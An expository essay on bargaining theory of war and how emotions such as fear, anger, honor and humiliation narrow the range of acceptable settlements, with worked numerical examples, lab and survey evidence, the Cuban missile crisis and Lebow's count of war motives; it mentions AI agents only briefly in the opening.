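# Fear, honor, anger and revenge as causes of war, and what changes when the agents are AI systems

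## War as failed bargaining, and where emotion enters

The bargaining theory of war, shared by political science and economics, seeks to explain why states and other armed groups fight over things they could have divided by agreement. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two opponents would usually do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them. A much older view is that people go to war mainly because they are afraid, have been insulted, or want revenge. Some theorists hold that these passions also keep the peace, since few people attack an opponent who is certain to take revenge. The dispute now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. They might lack these passions, or they might pick up something in training that works the same way.

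Bargaining theory is now the usual way to explain war. IGCC (2025), an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, describes it as a new paradigm in which a conflict of interest is necessary for war but insufficient to explain it. If one side is clearly going to win, the other could give in at the outset and avoid the deaths. If the two would fight to a standstill, they could agree to that outcome without fighting. When they go to war anyway, something must have prevented a settlement.

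### The puzzle and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon gave this puzzle its standard form. He argued that most explanations of war are incomplete. The absence of a world government explains why states are able to fight, and the prospect of gaining more than it loses explains why a government might prefer war to doing nothing, but neither explains why it would prefer war to every possible deal with the enemy.

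For example, suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if A gets between 50 and 70. The settlements in this range are called the bargaining range.

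In general, if the prize is worth *V*, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, the range runs from *pV* − *a* to *pV* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war. The balance of power shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to 70–90, which is still 20 wide. On this account, even a weak state should get a deal, though a bad one.

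Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. In half a sentence, he also excluded states that enjoy fighting "as a consumption good". Much of the case that emotion causes war falls under that exception.

### Why rational opponents still fight

Fearon gave two answers that he found convincing and a third that he found weaker.

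One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them. Suppose A cannot tell whether war would cost B 10 or 30. If it would cost B 30, B would accept A taking 90. A can demand 70 and be sure of peace, or demand 90 and risk war. If A thinks it 60 percent likely that B's costs are high, it gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average by demanding 90, so it does so and accepts a 40 percent risk of war. War can then break out even though neither side has made a mistake. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high. Fearon's historical case is July 1914, when Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some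 blustering in St. Petersburg".

The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal or threat fails because one side will later have reason not to honor it. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A wins with probability 0.6 if they fight this year and 0.9 if they fight later. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 590 to A and 390 to B. Both would do better with a steady 60–40 split, which is worth 600 to A and 400 to B. But from next year A will be strong enough to hold B to a total of 80 over the remaining nine years, because a war would be worth only that much to B by then. Even if A hands over this year's entire prize, B can expect only 180 from peace, compared with 390 from war, so B attacks now.

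An advantage to striking first also reduces the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. In the one-shot example, suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.5 if B attacks. A then needs 60 to hold back and B needs 40, which uses up the whole prize, so neither side gains by choosing peace over attacking.

Fearon's weaker answer is that some goods, such as a throne, are indivisible. Yet states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would be worth 10 more to each side than a war with the same odds. But the loser would have to abide by the draw, and Powell (2006) concluded that indivisibility is a kind of commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

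### Fear, honor and interest

Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, is the usual source for the rival view. He has Athenian envoys address the Spartans shortly before the Spartans vote for war. *Collections* (2019), a blog commentary, describes the speech as a defense of how Athens acquired its empire and of its decision to keep it. The envoys name three motives: fear, honor and interest. *Thucydides Roundtable, Book I* treats the first appearance of the triad as a historical account, in which Athens was moved first by fear of the Persians, then by the honor of leading the Greek defense, and then by interest. Later readers turned the triad into a general theory, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has counted wars by motives much like these. Fearon's model already includes interest, but fear and honor still have to be fitted into it.

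### What emotion does to the arithmetic

An emotion here means an appraisal, which is a judgment about how an event affects what one cares about, together with a tendency to act. Anger combines the judgment that someone has deliberately and unfairly done harm with a tendency to punish them, even at a loss. Fear combines a judgment of danger with a tendency to escape or prevent it. This definition leaves out what an emotion feels like, so one can apply it to a government or a machine without first settling whether either feels anything.

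In the example with the prize of 100, suppose B is angry and would get satisfaction worth *r* from fighting A. War is then worth 30 + *r* to B, and the most that B will let A take falls from 70 to 70 − *r*. Humiliation, the experience of being lowered in one's own or others' eyes in a way that feels undeserved, makes settling worse instead of making war better. If conceding humiliates B, every settlement is worth *h* less to B, and the upper limit falls to 70 − *h*. If *r* is 12, the range of settlements that both sides will accept shrinks from 50–70 to 50–58. Once the deduction reaches 20, no settlement is better than war for both sides.

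A can have such feelings too. Call the sum of all these satisfactions and humiliations, on both sides, *E*. A settlement that both prefer to war exists only if

*E* < *a* + *b*

So emotion can close the range by itself only if it outweighs both sides' combined losses from the war. It is not enough for B's anger to exceed B's own losses. If *r* is 15, B would rather fight than take the 40 that matches its odds of winning, but A can still prevent war by leaving B 48, because A avoids a loss of 10 by not fighting and can give B part of that. Anger on the two sides adds up, so 11 on each closes the range just as 22 on one side does. The emotion needed also depends heavily on how destructive the war would be, so a grudge big enough to close the range in a border skirmish may leave it wide open when war would ruin both countries.

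Some writers set the emotional term much higher. The economist Chris Blattman gives five reasons for war, one of which is "intangible incentives", including an intrinsic desire for revenge (summarized in Wiblin and Harris 2022, *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*). *Data and Five Reasons for War*, which works through the same list, allows that these incentives can have infinite value. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because a state with infinite *E* would refuse every settlement, and insulted and defeated states often sign peace treaties.

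But emotion can cause a war even when it is too weak to close the range. Suppose A does not know whether B is calm or has an *r* of 15. B will accept a demand of 55 either way, but will accept 70 only if calm. If A puts the chance that B is calm at 30 percent, demanding 70 gives A an expected 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56, slightly more than the 55 from the safe demand. A therefore demands 70 and runs a 70 percent risk of war. Both sides would still prefer some settlement to war, because *E* is at most 15 and the combined costs are 20. Anger creates the risk by narrowing the range and by being hard for A to see. Fearon suspected that narrower ranges in general may make private information harder to overcome.

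The angry side can also gain from its anger. An *r* of 15 raises the least that B will accept from 30 to 45, and if A knows this, A has to offer at least 45 to avoid war. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, built a bargaining model in which the actors' taste for conflict can differ from their material payoffs (the resources they gain or lose). They found that the tougher type wins better deals but gets into more fights.

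### Four routes into war

Emotion can lead to war by changing a side's payoffs. It can also change what that side believes, how it weighs risk and delay, and what it can commit to.

Emotion can distort beliefs. Suppose patriotic feeling leads B to put its chance of winning at 0.7, while A still puts its own at 0.6. B now thinks war is worth 60 and will let A have no more than 40, but A wants at least 50. B holds out because it has misjudged the odds, not because it enjoys fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, traced the optimism that precedes wars to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon added that a rational leader who meets an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent is stronger than expected, but he knew of no clear instance of a leader reasoning this way in any international crisis. This counts against the idea that leaders form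 their military estimates as ideal reasoners would, but it does not show that passion is to blame, since people also misjudge wars because wars are complicated.

Attitudes to risk matter because war is a gamble. If B is neutral about risk, it values a 40 percent chance of the whole prize at 40. If B is in the mood to gamble, it might value that chance at 65. After subtracting 10 for the cost of the war, it would still want 55 to stay at peace, which is more than A will leave it. Fearon doubted that many leaders are like this, though he offered Hitler as a possible exception. He compared such a leader to a compulsive gambler.

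Impatience can make war more or less likely. Someone who wants satisfaction today may give little thought to costs that arrive next year. But in the ten-year example, B attacks only because it looks ahead, and if it cared only about this year it would take the 100. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, found a similar effect in the laboratory. They had people bargain while the balance of power shifted, and measured their arousal by skin conductance. As the theory predicts, participants rejected offers when they expected the opponent to grow stronger. But when the shifts were large, arousal interfered with this forward reasoning, which suggests that emotional people are *less* prone to commitment problems. Skin conductance cannot distinguish anger from fear or excitement, and people in a laboratory may not behave like leaders deciding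 whether to go to war. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more emotion always makes war more likely.

The last way emotion can enter is by affecting what each side can commit to. Fearon noted that if the declining side could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. A lasting readiness to take revenge might commit it this way. But the same readiness can also make a side's promises less credible. If A expects B to avenge an old defeat as soon as it can, A has little reason to trust a truce with B.

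All of this could happen, but how often it does is much less certain. Long and Brecke (2016), in *The emotive causes of recurrent international conflicts*, argued that many wars between repeat opponents are hard to describe as planned and rational decisions. They offered three emotional models of such conflicts and a method for testing them, so their article is more a proposal for research than a finding. A war can also look senseless afterwards without having been emotional, as the gamble over B's hidden costs would if it failed.

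### How a state comes to act on emotion

A state has no feelings to act on. Its leaders do, and so do the people whose support the leaders need.

Leaders' own feelings matter more because leaders rarely bear the full cost of the wars they order. The inequality depends on the cost as the person deciding sees it. If the leaders of A and B each care about only a tenth of their country's losses, the combined cost that restrains them falls from 20 to 2, and a personal grudge worth 3 is enough to eliminate the bargaining range. Fearon left this kind of explanation out of his model, though he thought it very important in practice.

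Public pressure can push even a calm leader into war. *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* (Lehmann 2022) models an elected leader who wants both national prosperity and another term. After an enemy attack, some voters want the enemy punished and will re-elect the leader only for going to war. The rest want whichever course leaves the country richer. For each course, the leader multiplies what the nation would have left to consume by the share of voters who would reward that choice, then picks the course with the higher result. If peace would leave the country with twice as much as war, the leader still fights once the punishers exceed two-thirds of the electorate. If peace would leave it with ten times as much, the threshold is about 91 percent.

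These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the punishers want war whatever the consequences. Lehmann's evidence that such voters could be numerous comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. More than two-thirds of players turn down unfair offers, but they give up only the money they were offered. Lehmann also showed that the result can reverse, because an enemy who knows that the voters will not let their leader yield has less reason to attack.

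The public may also care about the terms of a settlement. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, reports that a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides split the disputed good evenly. This preference does little harm when the sides are nearly equal in strength. Suppose that for every unit A gets beyond half, B's leader suffers one unit of public anger. When A's chance of winning is 0.6, settlements that give A between 50 and 60 still beat war for both. When A's chance is 0.8, A will not take less than 70. That leaves B with 30, minus 20 for the anger, which is the same 10 that B expects from war, so no settlement leaves both better off than war. Trager also finds that belligerent talk from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed. An insulting speech by A's leader may therefore make each unit of concession more painful for B and prevent a settlement that A wanted.

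## Fear as a cause of attack and of restraint

Fear fits into bargaining theory more easily than honor does, because part of what people call fear is only a forecast. A government that "fears" its neighbor's new missiles may simply have estimated the chance of an attack and judged it too high, which requires no emotion. But fear is also an emotion that fixes attention on the danger, makes bad outcomes seem more likely, and prepares a person to flee or fight. Both the forecast and the emotion can lead a government to attack or to hold back.

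### Fear as a forecast

In the ten-year example above, B attacked because it expected A's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, but a much smaller rise would have been enough. If A's later chance is *p*, the most B can get from peace is this year's whole prize plus the value to B of a war next year, which comes to 100 + 900(1 − *p*) − 10. War now is worth 390 to B, so B attacks if it expects *p* to exceed two-thirds. For example, peace can give B as much as 405 if *p* is 0.65, but only 360 if *p* is 0.70.

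Forecasts can also cause a war when neither side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B split a prize of 100 by 60 to 40, and fighting costs each of them 10. A wins the whole prize with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. On average, B gets 40 from peace, 35 from striking first and 25 from being struck. B prefers peace to starting a war, but it will strike if it thinks the chance that A will attack is above one-third. A has the same threshold. Since each side knows this, A has reason to worry as soon as it hears that B fears an attack, even if B does not want A's share.

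A forecast of danger pushes an actor to attack when the danger comes from waiting, but holds it back when the danger comes from fighting. In the original one-shot example, if B learns that its losses from war would be 30 instead of 10, the least it will accept falls from 30 to 10, and the bargaining range for A's share grows from 50–70 to 50–90. Deterrence by punishment relies on this effect.

### Fear as an emotion

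Emotional fear changes the estimates in these calculations. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn (2020), in *Deterrence*, collect the psychological findings. Frightened people become pessimistic and averse to risk, feel uncertain and not in control, and tend to freeze, flee or fight. Anger makes people optimistic, willing to take risks, and confident that they are certain and in control.

Pessimism can make war more likely. If the evidence supports a 25 percent chance that A is about to strike, B will wait if it stays calm, but it will attack if fear raises its estimate to 40 percent. In the ten-year example, misreading a future *p* of 0.65 as 0.70 has the same effect. But pessimism about the fighting itself makes war less likely. If B thinks its chance of winning is 30 percent rather than 40, it will settle for 20.

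Risk aversion usually favors peace, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. A frightened B might value a 40 percent chance of a prize worth 100 at only 30. After subtracting 10 for the losses from war, B would accept a settlement of 20, so A could take up to 80 without a fight. Fear makes B easier to exploit, though less likely to go to war. But when someone thinks waiting is also a gamble, risk aversion doesn't clearly favor either waiting or attacking.

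Fear can also keep people from acting. General Douglas MacArthur, commanding in the Philippines, could not reach a decision for more than six hours after he learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the delay made the Japanese raids later that day much more destructive. The psychologist David Winter describes this as a paralysis of decision in Jervis, McDermott and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 28*, a set of reviews of a book on emotion in international crises. Fear is only one possible explanation for it.

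Exaggerated threats don't always come from fear either. Even a calm analyst can overestimate a threat because they can imagine a path that leads to it. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017), in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, illustrate this mistake among experts with a remark by Dick Cheney. As US vice president, he said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty". A small risk of a large enough catastrophe does justify a major response. But if an attack would do 10,000 units of damage, removing a 1 percent chance of it is worth 100. Treating the attack as certain raises that to 10,000, which might seem enough to justify a war.

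### Arousal and the refusal of offers

In the laboratory experiment described earlier, Renshon and colleagues found that more aroused participants were less likely to reject a deal when power shifted sharply. Rejection was the better strategy in that game, so arousal made people more peaceful but worse at playing it. This result is evidence against the idea that fear works mainly by making people dread a stronger opponent, because such dread should make frightened people especially quick to reject a deal today.

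Renshon and colleagues then ran a second experiment that added elements of the institutions states might use to solve commitment problems, and these had the effect on individuals that the theory predicts. Together, the two experiments suggest that reassuring a declining state requires some guarantee that its rival will keep the deal later. Calming the state is not enough, because a calm state sees the coming shift in power more clearly.

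Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* reaches a similar conclusion with a bargaining model and a laboratory test of it. In the model, bargaining strength changes over time, and a higher chance of meeting again leads to more waste because the weaker side has more future to lose. In many other games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

But arousal affects people differently. In the two experiments in *The Polarizing Effect of Arousal on Negotiation*, raising people's arousal worsened the results of those who already disliked negotiating and improved the results of those who liked it. The effect that Renshon and colleagues found may therefore be an average of different reactions in different people.

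Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that experienced leaders tend to bargain more strategically than ordinary people, but are also more prone to overconfidence. If so, leaders may be better than laboratory participants at seeing why they should attack a rising rival now. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also describe another experiment by Tingley, in which participants read about a declining United States and a rising China. The participants reasoned about the power shift in widely different ways, and many didn't follow the logic of the commitment problem at all.

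### Americans after September 11

Better evidence on fear as a distinct emotion comes from a survey experiment conducted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country. A companion article by the same team, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), describes the questions. In November 2001, participants at home estimated the chance of five terror-related events over the next 12 months, such as being injured in an attack, and of three everyday risks, such as other violent crime.

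To separate fear from anger, the researchers showed people clips from real news coverage of the attacks. They had chosen the clips through pilot tests, selecting some that provoked fear and others that provoked anger, according to their account reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008). Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern held for the fear and anger people already felt, which suggests that the clips alone did not produce it. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

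The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people saw a 20 percent chance of a terrorist attack directly affecting them within a year, and put the average American's risk at 48 percent. Even the 20 percent figure would be right only if terrorism directly affected about 57 million Americans in a year. The two figures also contradict each other, because the average American's risk is the average of everyone's own risk. Fear alone does not explain why people exaggerated the danger yet thought others faced more of it than they did.

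ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry supported tougher policies than people who were mainly fearful, although the angry group thought another attack less likely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frightened public drives its government into preventive war, and fits better with a public that wants punishment. But the comparison is between angry and fearful people, so fearful people may still have been more hawkish than calm ones, and supporting a tough policy on terrorism is not the same as supporting a war.

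The same team's later paper, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff), found that priming anger led people to offer more causes for the attacks than priming sadness did. Fischhoff told Medical News Today (2005) that leaders who let themselves become angry "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs". *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed a national sample through late 2002 and found that judgments of risk also changed in line with people's reported experiences, so emotion was not the only influence. These studies extend the original finding, but they come from one group of researchers studying one unusual event, and a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

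### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Many people regard the Cuban missile crisis as the clearest case of fear keeping the peace. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing them, but chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that he would "dismantle the arms, which you describe as offensive", according to ICWA's *Dateline Moscow*, a recollection by the journalist who then ran the CBS bureau in Moscow. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

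Both leaders showed some signs of fear. Winter's review in Jervis and colleagues quotes an account of Kennedy's first reaction as "a wave of disbelief, shock, anger, and fear". Kennedy seems to have expressed the anger first. He told his national security adviser, "He can't do that to me!" and said at the first meeting of his advisers, "We're going to take out those missiles." Over the following days he held off from responding quickly and overruled military advice. At the height of the crisis he told a friend that he would rather his children be "red than dead". Khrushchev warned Kennedy in a letter that without wisdom the two countries would clash "like blind moles" and exterminate each other.

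The evidence about Khrushchev is weaker than the evidence about Kennedy. The Soviet archives have so far yielded only thin summaries of what the leadership discussed, and Khrushchev's fall from power two years later probably influenced his colleagues' memoirs. The letter is also doubtful evidence of his feelings, since he wrote it to persuade Kennedy. Winter suggests that seeing a performance of the opera *Boris Godunov*, in which a guilty ruler dies as his country is invaded, helped soften Khrushchev's tone, which began to change the next day. This suggestion can't be tested because it rests on one leader and one performance.

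The rival explanation is that Kennedy and Khrushchev worked out that a war would be ruinous. The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis* describes both as acting coolly, with Khrushchev giving up the missiles only for a public guarantee that the United States would not invade Cuba. Bargaining theory predicts such a deal. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, any division of the prize is better for both than war. Two leaders with no feelings would want a deal too, so we cannot conclude from the peaceful ending that fear was responsible.

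Kennedy's change of mind is more useful evidence. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) uses the Cuban missile crisis to test a hypothesis from deterrence theory, and traces the thinking of Kennedy's main advisers from the start of the crisis to the October 20 decision to blockade Cuba. The basic danger stayed much the same during those days, but Kennedy first wanted an air strike and then chose a blockade. He said afterwards that if he had had to act in the first twenty-four hours, he did not think "we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did".

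One explanation of Kennedy's restraint is emotional: his anger faded and his fear remained. Another is based on calculation: he needed several days to think through what the Soviets would do after an air strike. The record fits both, and both may be true. It strongly supports fear as a judgment, because Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly believed that a nuclear war could happen and would be a catastrophe. There is much weaker support for the claim that the *emotion* of fear made them more careful than that belief alone would have, though it is plausible.

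Winter would object that this separates emotion from reasoning too neatly. He argues that emotions supply the goals that reasoning serves, so a leader who did not care whether his children lived would have had nothing to calculate. That is true, but a leader can care about an outcome without being frightened at the time, just as someone can buy fire insurance because they care about their house without being afraid of fire.

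A leader's emotions may also have mattered because his opponent took them into account. Rose McDermott, another of the reviewers, notes that Khrushchev thought Kennedy might not be in control of his feelings, partly because he had found him weak and volatile when they met in Vienna. She suggests that this doubt made Khrushchev more cautious and may have helped to defuse the crisis. If she is right, Khrushchev could have been reasoning coolly and still have backed down because of what he believed about Kennedy's emotions.

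The possible role of luck is another reason not to give fear or calculation too much credit for the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent scholarship, finds that historians increasingly see the crisis as a near-catastrophe with a lucky outcome. If the outcome depended largely on luck, the same two leaders with the same fears might have ended up at war.

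### When a threat produces anger

Deterrence is supposed to work by frightening the target. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn argue that early deterrence theorists oversimplified this by assuming that a threat produces fear and that the frightened opponent then calculates rationally and gives way. This would hold only if fear didn't affect people's thinking or always improved it in the same way. The theorists also left out the target's interpretation of the threat, which comes before any emotion. A target who sees the threat as a danger to their plans will probably be afraid, while one who sees it as a rival unfairly blocking them will probably be angry. Richard Ned Lebow, whom they cite, pointed out that targets can take threats as provocations.

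The difference can decide whether a threat succeeds. Suppose B would gain 20 by seizing an island, and A threatens a punishment that would make B lose 50. If B thinks A is 80 percent likely to carry out the threat, seizing the island is worth 20 − 40 = −20, and B doesn't attack. But suppose the threat makes B angry. Angry people tend to be optimistic, so B puts the chance of punishment at 50 percent, which raises the value of the seizure to −5. If defying A also gives B satisfaction worth 10, the value rises to 5 and B takes the island. If A had said nothing, B might still have expected some punishment and would not have had the satisfaction of defiance.

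A threat can also fail by producing too much fear. The political scientist Amir Lupovici notes in E-International Relations that a badly frightened target may conclude it has nothing to lose, because the other side will attack whatever it does. Suppose the island is worth 20 to B and being punished is worth −50, and B thinks A is 90 percent likely to punish it for taking the island and 60 percent likely to punish it anyway. Taking the island is then worth 20 − 45 = −25 and holding back is worth −30, so B takes it. B is deterred only if it thinks taking the island makes punishment at least 40 percentage points more likely, and a terrifying threat can raise both probabilities while bringing them closer together.

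Lupovici also reports Lebow's argument about states that are already acting out of fear. A threat confirms their worst suspicions and persuades them that backing down would invite more demands, so they stand firm or make threats of their own. Lebow thought this cycle drove the big crises of the Cold War.

Researchers can't easily measure how often threats backfire like this. Lupovici notes that when deterrence succeeds, they have to explain a non-event by an emotion nobody can observe. Leaders also have good reason to hide their fear, both from their own public and from the enemy. The main evidence comes from case studies such as Robin Markwica's *Emotional Choices* (reviewed in Jervis and colleagues), which traces the emotions of Khrushchev in 1962 and of the Iraqi president Saddam Hussein in 1990–91, when each faced American threats of force. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn conclude from Markwica's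 work that fear and humiliation can each lead a target to back down or to resist, depending on the context.

The effect of fear depends partly on whether the threatened side has an acceptable way out. During the Cuban missile crisis, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised Kennedy to make it as easy as possible for Khrushchev to back down. He predicted that Khrushchev would want to say he had saved Cuba from invasion, and Khrushchev did use that justification with his colleagues. In the Gulf crisis, President George H. W. Bush refused to offer Saddam anything similar, saying "I don't care about face," and the crisis ended in war. The two crises differed in many other ways, most obviously in that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn also warn that inducements are not necessarily safe, since a pleased opponent may become confident and take more risks.

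## Honor, status and humiliation

When Llewellyn Thompson told Kennedy to make it easy for Khrushchev to back down, he assumed that leaders care about how a settlement looks as well as what it contains. A government may reject a deal that gives it as much as it could expect from war because the deal would damage the country's honor, status or reputation, or humiliate the people who have to sign it. These four concerns are easy to confuse, but they affect bargaining in different ways, and a calculating state has reason to care about only some of them.

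### What a concession can cost besides territory

A state has a reputation for resolve when others believe, based on its past behavior, that it is unlikely to back down in a certain kind of dispute. Status is a position in a ranking that others recognize. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, suggest that states have more control over their reputation than over their status, which others have to grant. Honor is a claim to respect that both its holder and the audience think the holder must defend when challenged. Humiliation is an experience, so a leader can feel it in private, though Dafoe and colleagues note that it usually does more damage when everyone knows that everyone else saw what happened.

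Reputation can prevent a settlement even without emotion. In the one-shot example with a prize of 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and A can take anything between 50 and 70 without a fight. Suppose B has two other neighbors, and each will seize something worth 12 if it sees B give way to A. B would then lose 24 later by giving way, so it needs at least 54 from the settlement. That leaves A at most 46, so A would rather fight. If A were the one who would take the extra 24 later, it could accept 24 less today, and the range would be as wide as before. Reputation prevents a settlement here only because outsiders would profit from B's concession.

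Status works similarly. Suppose a victory would bring A status worth 40 to it and no settlement would. With a 0.6 chance of winning, A now values war at 74, more than the 70 that B will concede. But status is relative, so when one state rises, another falls. If B would lose as much status as A gains, B expects to lose 24 more from war and will concede up to 94. The settlements both sides prefer to war now run from 74 to 94, a range still 20 wide. The desire for status eliminates this range by itself only if much of the loss falls on bystanders. For example, a rising power might join the great powers by beating a weak neighbor, and the existing great powers would lose status because they would share their rank with one more state.

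A state can defend its honor by fighting bravely, even if it loses. If B values defending its honor at 25, it gets the full 25 from fighting, whatever the odds, and that is enough to close the bargaining range. If B wants status that it values at 25 but can gain only by winning, its 0.4 chance of victory reduces the expected value to 10. A weak state may therefore fight a hopeless war for honor, while the prospect of status mainly motivates states that expect to win.

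How much a concession humiliates B (the term *h* in the first section) often depends on how A makes the offer. B might accept 35 after a respectful negotiation but refuse 40 if A presents it as an ultimatum. In principle this makes humiliation the easiest of the four problems to fix, since A gives up much less by being courteous than by ceding territory.

### Means and ends

A state that wants something only as a means should stop wanting it when it is no longer useful. States' desire for a reputation for resolve fits this pattern fairly well. Dafoe and colleagues cite Barbara Walter, who found that governments have more reason to resist separatists, and do resist them more, when many other groups might make similar demands. They also cite Todd Sechser, who found that states are more likely to resist threats from challengers they will probably face again, such as powerful neighbors. Dafoe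 found that leaders behave differently in conflicts during their early years in office than during their later ones, as one would expect if they care more about reputation while they still have time to use it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, argue that a reputation for resolve matters most before a crisis begins, when a potential challenger has little else to go on. In a crisis, the other side's diplomacy and military preparations provide fresher evidence. As an example of reputation's influence, they report that Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, cited a long history going back to the Suez crisis of 1956 when he spoke about the Falklands War. If Argentina counted on Britain to give way again in 1982, it was wrong, so a reputation for weakness can invite an attack even when it is inaccurate.

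High status may help a state get its way more often because others expect to defer to it, but people also want esteem for its own sake. Lebow notes in *The Past and Future of War* (2010) that governments have spent vast sums on colonies, national airlines and space exploration, often without expecting to make the money back. He thinks people project their need for self-esteem onto their country and feel better about themselves when it wins.

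Honor is harder to treat as a means to an end. A state may benefit when others believe it will defend its honor whatever the consequences. But if they know it acts only on calculated self-interest, they will expect it to give way whenever fighting would do it more harm. A reputation for honor is therefore most useful to a state that values honor partly for its own sake. Dafoe and colleagues add that in many cultures honor covers several expectations at once, so someone who shows cowardice is also trusted less to be honest and behave well. This gives even a calculating state a reason to fight over something small.

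Avoiding humiliation is almost by definition an end in itself, because it means avoiding an experience. In practice, this motive is hard to separate from concern for reputation. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, a 1965 US Defense Department memo by John McNaughton attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. McNaughton described this aim as avoiding a humiliating defeat to the country's reputation as a guarantor, which combines the feeling of humiliation with a strategic concern for reputation.

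The best candidates for acts done purely for honor are decisions to fight on without hope of gain. Lebow finds several in the First World War. He argues that the Austrian emperor, Franz Josef, and his chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, saw the assassinations at Sarajevo as a challenge that diplomacy could not answer, and that the German Kaiser saw himself as Franz Josef's second in a duel. Conrad then sent most of his forces against Serbia, although the main threat came from Russia. When the German government considered an armistice in 1918, General Ludendorff and Admiral Tirpitz argued for a last battle on German soil, which they did not expect to win. Germany as a whole had little material reason to fight that battle, though the officers may have hoped that fighting to the end would preserve the army's prestige at home.

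### Lebow's count of motives

To find out how often such motives lead to war, Lebow listed the wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved a great power, a rising power or a dominant power (a great power well ahead of the rest). His list has 94 of the roughly 150 wars fought in that period. For each, he used histories and some original documents to decide who started it and why. He sorted the motives into five categories, including "interest", which means wealth, and "standing", his word for status. He assigned more than one motive to some wars, so the total is 107 motives.

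| Motive | Number of wars | Share of the 107 motives | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

The 58 percent is a share of motives, although Lebow sometimes describes it as a share of wars. In a later summary, *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013), he says that standing was "a primary or secondary motive" in the 62 wars, so it was not the main motive in all of them. Standing was a motive in 21 of the 24 nineteenth-century wars but only 17 of the 31 twentieth-century wars.

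He designed his coding rules to favor motives other than standing. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security, and he assigned more than one motive where historians seriously disagreed. For example, he gave security and standing equal weight in the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more. He put Hitler's attacks on Western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation.

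Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust the results. Christopher Coker, in Ethics & International Affairs (2011), endorsed Lebow's claim that Lebow's book *Why Nations Fight*, which uses the same data, is the most systematic study of the causes of war yet written. Coker was not entirely independent, since Lebow thanks him in the preface for discussing the argument. Eric Moody, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, doubted that secondary sources could establish the motives of people who died centuries ago. Leaders often had several motives at once, and the records they left mix explanation with self-justification. For example, when Frederick the Great took Silesia from Austria in 1740, he gained a rich province and a place among Europe's powers, and it is hard to say which he wanted more.

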